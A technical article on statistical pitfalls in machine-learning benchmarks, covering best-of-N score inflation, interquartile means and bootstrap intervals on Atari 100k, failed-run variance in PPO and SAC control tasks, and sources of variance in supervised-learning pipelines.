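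SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed from its expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over DrQ at standard test settings. Using more runs in each study would reduce this bias, but averaging the medians of many five-run studies would not remove it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the width of the intervals that medians on this benchmark need about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. This is a rule of thumb and, unlike the power calculation for a single task, does not start from a chosen difference.

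### The score-lift test

To test how large an improvement could be detected from the median, the team compared SPR with itself. They drew two independent sets of runs and raised every score in one set by a known percentage. Reliably detecting a 25% increase from the median took 25 runs per game, and a 10% increase took 100.

Two identical copies of SPR could appear up to 20% apart in median score after 100 runs each. This is consistent with the result for the 10% lift only if 20% is the full width of the interval or a rare extreme, because an interval reaching 20% on both sides of zero would be too wide to confirm a 10% gain. In either case, a lead of a few percent in median score is not evidence of a better algorithm, even with far more runs than papers usually report.

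### How CURL came to lead DER

CURL adds a training task to DER in which the agent learns to recognize two differently cropped copies of the same screen images as a match. *CURL* reported a median of 17.5% of human level, against 16.1% for DER. According to Agarwal and colleagues, CURL's figure came from 20 runs and DER's from 5, so by the usual standard CURL's was better supported.

However, the two figures measured different things. The standard protocol scores an agent at the end of training. The CURL paper evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest result. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above the published figures for CURL. Under the standard protocol, their 100 runs strongly favoured DER over CURL.

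More seeds can't correct this. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.30 and ten independent evaluations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. For normally distributed scores, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected result is

0.30 + 1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.377.

The standard error is about 0.007 for the average over 20 runs and about 0.0007 over 2,000 runs, but both averages are around 0.377, so extra runs add precision without removing the inflation. Real agents improve during training, so their early evaluations are seldom the highest and the inflation is usually smaller than in this example. The inflation is never negative, because the highest of ten results cannot be lower than the last one.

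Taking the maximum also inflates the scores of inconsistent agents more. If the standard deviation were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the same agent would appear to score 0.454. Clary, Foley and colleagues had already warned in *Let's Play Again* (2019) that choosing models by their maximum score favours those with high variance over those with a high expected score.

The DER that Agarwal and colleagues tested was not quite the one in CURL's comparison, which weakens the verdict on the two algorithms. DER is mostly Rainbow with different hyperparameters. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) made it by having Rainbow start learning earlier and by raising, from 3 to 20, the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards directly. Agarwal and colleagues found no public code for DER, wrote their own version and set this number to 10, as DrQ and SPR do. Part of their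 DER's strength may come from that setting. The comparison of the two protocols is not affected, because it used the same DER throughout.

SUNRISE, another algorithm built on DER, had a related problem. The SUNRISE paper tried eight hyperparameter settings with three runs each and kept the best setting separately for every game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a hyperparameter that changed nothing, and the selection alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage. More runs would reduce this bias, unlike CURL's, because SUNRISE's maximum is taken after averaging over runs, while CURL's was taken within each run. The best of eight equally good settings scores on average 1.42 standard errors too high, and the standard error shrinks as each setting gets more runs.

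When a paper reports the best of N training runs, the method under test is "train N agents and keep the best", and all N runs together count as one run of that method. This is still true if, as some researchers argue in defense of the practice, a user could do the same.

### Four remedies in a small example

Agarwal and colleagues accept that 100 runs are impractical for most laboratories. They propose tools for studies with 3 to 10 runs per task and provide them in a software library, rliable. The table gives invented normalized scores for two algorithms, with three runs on each of four games.

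| Game | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.00, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.00, 4.00, 5.00 | 1.50, 2.00, 2.50 |

A has the higher mean, 1.23 against 0.79, entirely because of game 4. B has the higher median, 0.55 against 0.45.

The **interquartile mean** (IQM) pools all runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. In this example, it drops three scores at each end and averages the middle six. B's middle six range from 0.30 to 0.80 and average 0.55. A's are 0.04, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 1.00, which average 0.46. A few huge scores can't dominate the IQM, and it is steadier than the median because it uses half of all the scores. Going from 3 to 100 runs changed SPR's expected IQM by only 0.006, compared with 0.05 for its expected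 median.

A **stratified bootstrap** gives an interval for the IQM. A computer draws three scores at random from A's three in game 1, with replacement, so it may draw one score twice and miss another. It does the same for the other games, calculates the IQM of the twelve scores, and repeats all this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. "Stratified" means that the computer draws within each game, so every game always contributes three scores. B's interval runs from 0.48 to 0.62 and A's from 0.17 to 0.65. A's is so wide because some resamples contain its failed run in game 3 three times and others not at all. To compare the algorithms, the computer resamples both and subtracts one IQM from the other. A has the higher IQM in about a quarter of the resamples, so these data do not establish that B is better.

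The real benchmark has more scores to draw from. Three runs on each of its 26 games give 78, as Agarwal and Castro (2021) point out in *RLiable*.

A **performance profile** is a curve showing the fraction of runs that score above each threshold. Of B's 12 runs, 8 score above 0.3, compared with 6 of A's 12. Above 2.0, B has 1 run and A has 3. The curves cross, so neither algorithm is better at every threshold, which a single average would not show. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean.

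The **probability of improvement** is the chance that a random run of B beats a random run of A on the same game, averaged over the games. With three runs each there are nine pairs per game, and a tie counts as half a win. B wins 9 pairs in game 1, 7 in game 2, 3.5 in game 3 and none in game 4. The average is 19.5 out of 36, or 0.54. The measure ignores the size of each win, so B's tiny advantage in game 1 counts as much as A's large one in game 4. On Procgen, another suite of games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements scored only 50 to 70% on this measure.

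### Where the intervals fail

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs per game, because so few runs seldom include an algorithm's extreme scores and resampling can't add them. For a mean of n runs, the bootstrap also underestimates the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 for three runs and 0.95 for ten. Averaging over more games doesn't fix this, because the same underestimate occurs in each game. A nominal 95% interval for an average over many games with three runs each would cover the true value only about 89% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals against 200 runs of DER and found good coverage from about ten runs. For single games, many intervals still covered the true value too rarely with 30 runs.

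Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. They conclude in *Position* that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per task. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small classic tasks, which gave them almost exact averages, and then drew smaller samples from these runs. However, they required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time. This stricter standard depends on the far tails of each distribution, where resampling a few runs works worst. They also used means, not IQMs. Ten runs may therefore be enough for one algorithm's IQM on Atari 100k and still be too few for a complete ranking.

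Even a correct interval shows only how much results would vary if an algorithm were retrained on the same 26 games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games in a larger Atari suite, the intervals became much wider. All their runs of a given algorithm used the same hyperparameter setting. They state that their tools evaluate performance after tuning, and suggest that a performance profile over runs with different settings might show how sensitive a method is to those settings.

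### Objections to trimming

In the small example, the IQM left out game 4 entirely for both algorithms. Lim and colleagues found the same problem on the real benchmark. Among agents that learn a model of the game and train inside it, almost all runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fell in the top quarter of scores, and almost all runs of Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway fell in the bottom quarter. The IQM was meant to remove unusual runs but removed whole games, so an author could neglect those games without lowering the IQM.

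They also object to the optimality gap, another of the 2021 proposals, because it measures only how far scores fall short of human level and ignores progress beyond it. The agent DIAMOND had the best mean, 1.46, but it was the worst of the agents compared on the 13 games that earlier agents had found hardest. Its average on those games was 21 times lower than on the other 13.

Their alternative averages the scores within each half of the games and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which stays low if either is low. This exposes DIAMOND's weakness, but when one average is very low, even large gains in the other barely change the result. If the averages are 0.2 and 10, the result is 0.39, and raising the 10 to 100 gives 0.40. Lim and colleagues introduced the measure alongside their own agent, which ranks first on it, and they used the results of four particular agents to split the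 games into halves.

Trimming can also hide failed runs. *SUN* (2026) compares methods that teach agents to explore. One variant ranks second by IQM but fifth by median on one of the paper's two measures, because it collapses on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. Jordan and colleagues prefer a measure that includes the lowest scores if the aim is an algorithm that works dependably on every task. The IQM leaves those scores out, so it is a poor basis for calling a method reliable, although it can summarize typical performance well.

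### Use in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the tools had become common in reinforcement learning, though the evidence for this is a set of examples, not a count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports IQMs with stratified bootstrap intervals for Atari games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the IQM and performance profiles on Atari 100k, with five seeds per game. Researchers have adopted the statistics, which take almost no computation, more readily than they have increased the number of runs.

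The IQM is now also used beyond its original purpose. *Celo* (2025) applies it to learned optimizers, which are training algorithms that are themselves trained. *KernelGenBench* (2026) defines it for the speed of AI-written code but uses the geometric mean in its main tables. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates it across the seeds of a single task. There, the IQM leaves out the best and worst quarters of the training runs on that task, so it doesn't show how often training fails.

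*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses two better summaries, the IQM and the optimality gap, but still finds that the apparent best algorithm depends on the metric, the data and the tuning budget. It compares the variation between hyperparameter settings with the variation between seeds, and recommends a way to divide the computing budget that removes more uncertainty than just running more seeds.

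## PPO in simulated control: failed runs hidden by an average

The interquartile mean leaves out failed runs by design. An ordinary mean includes them but can also hide them. If an algorithm averages 490 points, its agents may all score about 490, or most may score 700 while the rest learn nothing. Someone who can train only one agent needs to know which is the case.

Results for two standard algorithms for training simulated robots show how often this matters. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gathers a batch of experience, uses it to improve the policy while limiting how much the policy can change, and then discards the batch. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) stores its experience for reuse and rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran each algorithm with 100 seeds on each of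 59 control tasks, at one default hyperparameter setting. They scored a run by its average reward per episode over all of training, so a run that learns late scores lower than one that learns early, even if both end up equally good.

The score distributions were roughly normal, lopsided with one long tail, or split into two peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a normal distribution. About 32% of the distributions showed no significant departure from normality. With 100 runs, the test detects departures too small to matter in practice, so the other 68% are not all as extreme as the example that follows.

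### Pendulum-swingup

In this task, the agent has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there, and is scored from 0 to 1,000. About 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored near 0. The interval within one standard deviation of the mean did not include their scores.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a fraction p of the runs fail and score 0, and all the others score 700. Then

mean = 700 × (1 − p)

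standard deviation = 700 × √( p(1 − p) )

With p = 0.3, the mean is 490 and the standard deviation is 321, so the interval runs from 169 to 811. All failed runs score below the interval, no successful run reaches its upper end, and no run scores near its middle. In this model, the lower end stays above 0 whenever fewer than half of the runs fail.

Tanaka and Mahmood conclude that the standard deviation underreports variation. This is slightly unfair, because even for normal scores, one standard deviation each way covers only about 68% of the runs, whereas the measure they propose covers 90%. For normal scores, 90% coverage takes 1.645 standard deviations each way, and here that gives an interval from −38 to 1,018, which includes every run. A standard deviation of 321 on a scale of 1,000 also indicates that the scores vary widely. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* describes a check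 that needs only the published figures. If the mean minus two standard deviations is negative for something that cannot be negative, a symmetric range around the mean is misleading. Here the result is −152, so a symmetric range would mislead.

The check can miss rarer failures. If 5% of the runs fail, the mean is 665 and the standard deviation is 153. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is then about 360 to 970, which looks unremarkable despite the failed runs.

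A confidence interval for the mean is an even worse measure of reliability, because it narrows with more runs even if the failure rate stays the same. In the example with 30% failures, it runs from about 426 to 554 after 100 runs and from about 470 to 510 after 1,000. Shading this interval around a learning curve therefore makes an unreliable algorithm look steadier as more runs are added.

The mean can also misrepresent the typical agent. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN, the algorithm that Rainbow extends, 250 times on Cartpole, a simple balancing task that counts as solved above 300 points. About 70% of the runs scored around 20, no better than random play, and 30% scored around 250. The mean was about 90, which would fit an agent that had learned a little, but hardly any run produced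 such an agent. With three seeds, a paper would report a mean of about 20 if all three runs failed (a 34% chance), about 97 if two failed (44%), and 173 or more otherwise. On another task, a smaller learning rate made good runs more frequent but no better, so a failure rate applies only to the hyperparameter setting used to measure it.

### Percentile ranges, tolerance intervals and plots of every run

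Tanaka and Mahmood propose sorting the scores and measuring the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the scale:

range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score)

They call this the min-max IPR-90, where IPR stands for inter-percentile range. In the simplified pendulum example, the percentiles are 0 and 700, so the range is 70%. For 11 of the 59 tasks, they had no theoretical maximum, so they used the highest and lowest returns in their own experiments. Those percentages would change if a later study reached higher scores. They suggest 5% as a rough standard for acceptable variation, which is the largest value they found when they trained image models.

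This range requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it leaves out failures that occur in fewer than 5% of runs. If 4% of the runs in the example failed, the range would be zero, while the standard deviation would still be 137. A wider range would include these failures but would depend on one or two extreme runs. Tanaka and Mahmood concede that their choice of 90% is a compromise with no theoretical basis.

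*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends a tolerance interval instead. This is a range that should contain at least a chosen percentage of all future runs, with a chosen level of confidence, such as at least 90% of runs with 95% confidence. To build one, the researcher sorts the scores, uses the binomial distribution to work out how many can be dropped without losing the stated confidence, and drops half of that number from each end. The interval is wider than the plain percentile range when there are few runs, because the sample percentiles are uncertain, and approaches that range as the number of runs grows.

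Such an interval requires at least 46 runs. With fewer, we cannot be 95% confident that even the full range from the worst run to the best contains 90% of future runs. With 20 runs the confidence is 61%, and with ten it is 26%. Tanaka and Mahmood consider the correction an unnecessary complication when the aim is to describe variation. That is reasonable with 100 runs, but with ten, readers need the correction to see that the range is mostly guesswork.

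Neither interval shows how many peaks the distribution of scores has. A range of 70% can come from two separate groups or from scores spread evenly between the same limits. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore also draw every run's learning curve faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The usual plot averages the runs at each moment of training, and for the pendulum this produces a curve that no agent followed. Patterson and colleagues found a milder case with DQN on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The median agent's score fluctuated much more during training than the smooth average did.

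A single number is still useful for summarizing a large benchmark, because plots take space and 59 tasks need 59 plots for each algorithm. For one task with ten runs, a plot with one dot per run is enough.

### Normalization layers and TD-MPC

If a few failed runs cause most of the variation, preventing those failures should remove most of it. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tried this in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* with DrQ-v2, an agent that controls simulated robots from images. They ran it with 40 seeds on each of five tasks chosen for their high variance. On one task, making a two-legged figure walk, several runs had learned nothing by the middle of training, and most of those never recovered.

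Bjorck and colleagues found that unlucky starting weights did not explain the failures, since two runs started from the same weights and initial experience had almost uncorrelated scores. They traced the failures to the last step of the network, which applies the function tanh to squeeze each output into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0002 at an input of 5. In failed runs, the inputs to tanh were so large that the agent kept pushing its joints with nearly full force. The training signal is multiplied by the slope, so it almost vanished, and the agent could not learn to correct its behavior.

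Their main remedy, penultimate normalization, rescales the output of the second-to-last layer to a length of 1, which keeps the inputs to tanh from growing too large. Together with a penalty on large inputs and an extra training task in the early steps, it cut the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 6 and raised the mean from 769 to 964. A smaller spread is not always an improvement, because an agent that fails on every run also has a small spread. Another technique they tried, spectral normalization, lowered the average standard deviation on the five tasks from 181 to 105, but the mean fell from 405 to 279.

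Tanaka and Mahmood tried PPO and SAC with penultimate normalization and with layer normalization, which rescales the values inside every layer. In PPO, these additions either narrowed the percentile range without lowering the median much or raised the median, and using both worked best. In SAC, the range mostly stayed the same or widened. They left all other hyperparameters at their default values, so SAC might still benefit at other settings. Bjorck and colleagues had expected the useful fixes to depend on the algorithm.

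The 2026 study also covers TD-MPC, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and its successor TD-MPC2. The table compares them with PPO and SAC on 48 tasks, with 100 runs per task. Scores and spreads are percentages of the maximum score, averaged over tasks. The two measures of spread cover only the 21 tasks where every algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored at least 200 of 1,000 points, because runs that all fail have little spread.

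| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps per run | 10 million | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Median score | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 5th-percentile score | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Tasks with 95th-percentile run below 200 points | 26 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

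TD-MPC varied least, using a twentieth of PPO's training steps. The methods rank the same by variability when only the last 100,000 steps of each run are counted, so the differences are not only due to some runs learning later than others. But TD-MPC's range is still more than twice the suggested 5%, and even its near-best runs achieved little on 17 tasks, so its consistency applies only to the tasks it can learn.

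An algorithm can score higher than another without being more consistent across runs. On five Atari games with 100 runs each, Rainbow's 5th-percentile score averaged 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th-percentile score averaged only 28%. Their percentile ranges were similar, at 14% for Rainbow and 17% for DQN.

### What ten clean runs show

Most studies have far fewer than 100 runs, and a small sample may contain no failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With PPO's 30% failure rate on the pendulum, ten runs would all succeed about 3% of the time, but with a 5% failure rate they would all succeed about 60% of the time.

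Patterson and colleagues (2023) describe a case of the second kind. On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of DQN runs score far below the rest. In a sample of ten runs that included none of these, the mean was too high, the spread was too small, and four of the confidence intervals they calculated missed the true mean. Another type of interval, which assumes very little about the distribution, did contain the true mean, but it was so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for a bootstrap. They judge about 20 runs enough to show the variation on this task. That seems optimistic, since 36% of samples of that size would contain no bad run.

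The calculation also works in reverse. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, find the highest rate still compatible with such a result by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives the 95% upper limit

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none failed | Upper limit for the failure rate | Chance of this result at a true rate of 30% | Chance at a true rate of 5% |
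|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 17% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | below 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | below 0.1% | 0.6% |

Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial produced no adverse events. Calling an algorithm reliable after ten good runs is the same mistake, since it could still fail a quarter of the time.

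Comparing methods takes even more runs. If one method fails in three of ten runs and another in none, Fisher's exact test for comparing such counts gives p = 0.21. With six failures in 20 runs against none in 20, p is 0.02. The researcher should decide what counts as a failure before seeing the scores, for instance any score no better than random play. The benchmark's rules also affect the scores. An agent in Mountain Car loses points until it gets up the hill, but a widely used version ends each episode after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues (2023) found that this short limit made another algorithm's scores look better and much less variable, because a stuck agent could no longer lose many points.

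### The case for the standard deviation

The standard deviation is familiar and compact, and it is needed to calculate a standard error or the number of runs a comparison requires. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* recommends it for approximately normal data, and the median with the interquartile range for skewed data. Green, Campbell and Koutoumanou (2026), in *When means and standard deviations are an incomplete summary*, also often prefer the median and quartiles when data are not normal. But the interquartile range is a poor substitute when some runs fail, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the scores and so misses any group of failures smaller than that.

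The 5th-to-95th percentile range can be inaccurate in small samples. With ten runs, each end is usually calculated by interpolating between the two most extreme scores on that side. For normally distributed scores, this makes the range about 21% too narrow on average, while the standard deviation is only about 3% too small. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that accuracy depends on the number of runs, but argue that even with five, the range is more faithful to the observed scores.

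The two measures often agree. They put the four algorithms in the table in the same order, and the fall in standard deviation from 350 to 6 on the walking task was unmistakable, so there is little to gain by no longer reporting the standard deviation. But a small standard deviation from ten runs is not proof of reliability, because the same ten runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. An author can avoid implying otherwise by plotting the ten scores and stating how many runs failed, with the upper limit for the failure rate.

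## Five supervised-learning pipelines: variation that seeds leave out

The 100 runs per task in the Atari and robot-control studies differed only in their seeds. But a benchmark score also depends on how the examples were split between training and test sets, and on which hyperparameters a search happened to find. Averaging over seeds alone keeps both fixed, so the average still depends on them.

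In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each choice matters in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers. They treated a score as the result of the whole pipeline of splitting the data, tuning the hyperparameters, training the model and testing it.

### Two hundred reseedings of each source

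The study covers five tasks: two on photographs, two on text and one on protein binding. VGG11, an 11-layer classifier, sorts the images of CIFAR-10, and another network labels every pixel of 2,913 photographs as background or as one of 20 kinds of object (PascalVOC). BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2, about 68,000 examples) and, in a separate task, whether one text follows from another (RTE, about 2,500). In the fifth task, a small network predicts how strongly a protein fragment binds to a molecule of the immune system, which is useful in the search for vaccines.

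For each task, the team set the hyperparameters to reasonable values. Then, for each source of variation in turn, they changed its seed 200 times and held everything else constant. The sources were the initial weights, the order of the training examples, random alterations to the images, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) and the sample of data. To vary the data, they used a bootstrap, drawing a training set at random with replacement and testing on examples they had not drawn.

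The data sample caused the most variation. The initial weights usually caused less than half as much variance, and the order of the examples caused about as much as the weights. Half the variance still corresponds to about 70% of the standard deviation, so the variation from seeds is not negligible. On the three classification tasks, the spread from resampling the data was close to the binomial noise of a finite test set. The data sample would therefore probably matter less in a benchmark with a very large test set.

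Two details limit how far these proportions apply to other studies. BERT always started from the same pretrained weights, so only its last layer had random initial weights, and the study does not cover variation from pretraining. Drawing with replacement also repeats some examples, so 4,000 draws from the 6,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class yield only about 2,900 different images, compared with 5,000 per class in the standard training set.

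The variances of the separate sources do not add up to the total. Summers and Dinneen also found that changing all their sources at once barely increased the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 300-million-weight language model. The standard deviation of the model's loss (a measure of its error) was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent contributions would have given 0.0105. But each figure comes from only five models and could easily be off by a third, so the 100 runs of Summers and Dinneen are better evidence.

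### Variation from the tuning procedure

To measure the effect of tuning, Bouthillier and colleagues fixed all other seeds and repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three methods. Each search had up to 200 trials, each a single training run at one setting. Random search draws settings from given ranges, and Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Grid search tries regularly spaced settings and has no randomness of its own, but someone has to choose where the grid starts and ends, so the team shifted both ends at random by up to half a step.

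On average, the three search methods caused about as much variance as the initial weights. In most cases the spread between searches stopped shrinking before the 50th trial, so a larger tuning budget would not have removed it. Each search covered only a few hyperparameters (four for CIFAR-10), and the team expects larger search spaces to behave differently.

This variance is the spread in results among settings that long searches had picked as the best, so it doesn't measure hyperparameter sensitivity. A method that fails at almost every setting could show very little variance if each search finds one of the few good settings. The result applies to users who tune as thoroughly as this team did, not to those who try five settings or keep the defaults. Whether two competing methods received equal tuning is a separate problem.

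The combined variation from all sources was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next on the same benchmarks.

### Pipelines in which seeds matter more

Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, made a similar comparison on four tabular datasets, including house prices and mortgage defaults. They tuned five algorithms, then retrained each with 50 training seeds on one split and with one training seed on 50 random splits. In all 20 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the middle half of the scores covered a wider range across splits than across seeds. The ratio of the two ranges went from just under 2 for some neural networks to about 16 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and so changes little when retrained with a new seed.

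In other pipelines, scores vary more across seeds than across resampled test examples. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained BERT and four similar language models with 100 seeds on three text tasks. They report the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Its standard deviation across seeds was above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases, while its standard deviation across resampled test examples was about 0.015 or less. Other researchers have published differences below 0.02 as improvements.

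However, Yuan and Zobel resampled only the test examples, not the training data. They also used the same learning rate for every model without tuning it, which may make training fail with some seeds. They reply that tuning would be a defence only if it were acceptable to pick a seed after seeing the results. But choosing a learning rate at which training works with most seeds doesn't require picking a lucky seed.

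*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also finds about twice as much variation from training as from sampling when a language model is fine-tuned. The ranking of the sources of variation therefore depends on the pipeline. A researcher can determine the ranking with a pilot in which some runs change only the seed and others change only the split.

### Tuning once or tuning for every run

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a method performs on average when someone tunes and trains it from scratch. What Bouthillier and colleagues call the ideal estimator goes through these steps k times and averages the k scores:

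1. Draw new seeds and a new split of the data.
2. Search for hyperparameters from the beginning.
3. Train with the best setting found.
4. Score the model on the test data.

The faster estimator runs only one hyperparameter search. It then trains k times with the resulting hyperparameters, using new seeds and possibly new data splits, and averages the scores. With 100 runs and 200 trials per search, the ideal estimator takes about 20,000 trainings and the faster one about 300. In the study, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with the ideal estimator and 21 hours with the faster one.

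Most papers use the cheap estimator and change only the seeds. Their runs are not independent, because all of them share one tuned setting and one split. If the search ended at a mediocre setting, all k scores are a little low together. Let v be the variance of a single run when everything can vary, and ρ the correlation between two runs that share the fixed choices. Then

variance of the average = v/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρv

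Adding runs shrinks the first part but not the second. The correlation ρ is also the share of v that comes from the choices held fixed across runs.

For ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.1v + 0.9 × 0.3v = 0.37v with 10 runs, and 0.05v + 0.95 × 0.3v = 0.335v with 20. The standard errors are 0.61√v and 0.58√v, so doubling the number of seeds cuts the standard error by only about 5%. With independent runs it would fall by 29%. In general, k correlated runs are worth

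k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, ten runs are worth 2.7, twenty are worth 3.0, and no number of runs is worth more than 3.3.

A paper's own scores don't show this. Its ten runs differ only in their seeds, so their standard deviation is about √(0.7v) and the reported standard error is 0.26√v. The true standard error is more than twice as large. With 20 runs, the reported standard error is 0.19√v and the true one is three times as large.

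The reported standard error is correct for the average score at this one setting and on this test set, but it is too small to reflect the uncertainty about how well the method would score if someone else split similar data and tuned it the same way.

### Why varying more gives a better average

Varying a source of variation from run to run makes the average more accurate, because the variance from that source then averages out instead of being shared by all runs. The total variance v of a single run stays the same. The table shows this for 20 runs, with v set to 1 and invented shares: the data split contributes 50% of v, the seeds 40% and tuning 10%. It assumes that the shares add up.

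| What changes between runs | Standard deviation of the 20 scores | Standard error calculated from them | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Seeds and split | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Seeds, split and tuning | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The version that changes only the seeds has the smallest error bar and the least accurate average. A reader who compares error bars across papers would trust it most.

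In the real tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues took the estimator that searches for hyperparameters only once and repeated it 20 times to see how much its averages varied. When only the initial weights changed, an average of 100 runs was at best as accurate as an average of two runs of the ideal estimator. When only the data changed, 100 runs were as accurate as 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When everything except the hyperparameters changed, they were as accurate as 2 to 100 ideal runs. The highest figure came from the protein task, where tuning had caused little variation. All these versions require the same computation: one search and 100 trainings. A researcher who can do 20 runs can therefore change the split along with the seed without extra computation.

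### Error rates of three decision rules

Someone who has the scores still has to decide whether method A is better than method B. To count wrong decisions, one has to know the truth, so the team simulated scores from normal distributions with the variances they had measured and set the true difference themselves. They then compared three rules for declaring A better:

- In one run of each method, A leads by at least 1.995 standard deviations.
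- On average over 50 runs of each, A leads by at least 1.995 standard deviations.
- A wins often enough in 50 pairs of runs: the 95% bootstrap interval for its probability of outperforming B lies above 0.5 and extends beyond 0.75.

A false positive means declaring A better when it wins at most half the time. A false negative means failing to declare A better when it wins at least 75% of the time.

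| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | about 10% | about 75% |
| Difference of averages | below 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

The third rule kept roughly these error rates even with the estimator that needs less compute, although it did better with the ideal one. The probability it uses is the Atari study's probability of improvement, applied to one task.

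To find the number of runs for this rule, Bouthillier and colleagues use a standard formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. If A truly wins with probability γ and both error rates are to be 5%, each method needs

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² / (6 × (γ − 0.5)²) runs.

This gives 29 runs for γ = 0.75, about 180 for 0.6 and more than 700 for 0.55. Their own rule records only a win or a loss for each pair, which uses less of the information in the scores. The usual approximation for such counts gives about 38 pairs instead of 29.

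### Where 1.995 and 0.75 come from

The average comparison's false-negative rate of 90% results from its threshold. If both methods have independent, normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, a method A that wins 75% of the time leads by 0.95 standard deviations on average. The threshold is 1.995 standard deviations, which corresponds to winning 92% of the time. The comparison therefore misses almost every method that wins between 75% and 92% of the time, however many runs it uses. An ordinary t-test on 50 independent runs of each method would detect a lead of 0.95 standard deviations more than 99% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues say that the threshold is the main problem with the average comparison, and that a t-test differs from it by adjusting the threshold to the variance and the number of runs.

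They chose 1.995 so that the threshold would match the average improvement on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements in their five tasks. Both numbers therefore depend on published improvements rather than on how large a difference would be useful. Publication favours large observed gains, and by the team's own analysis, some of the published improvements were probably noise.

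The probability of outperforming also depends on how the runs are paired. In the worked example from the beginning, the method scores higher in 72% of independent comparisons. If both methods share their splits and this gives their scores a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 79%, which takes it past the 0.75 threshold.

Another weakness is that only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75. If A wins 33 of 50 pairs, the interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.79 and A counts as better. If it wins 330 of 500, the same proportion, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.70 and the advantage counts as too small to be meaningful. The lower end would have to be above 0.75 to show that A wins at least 75% of the time.

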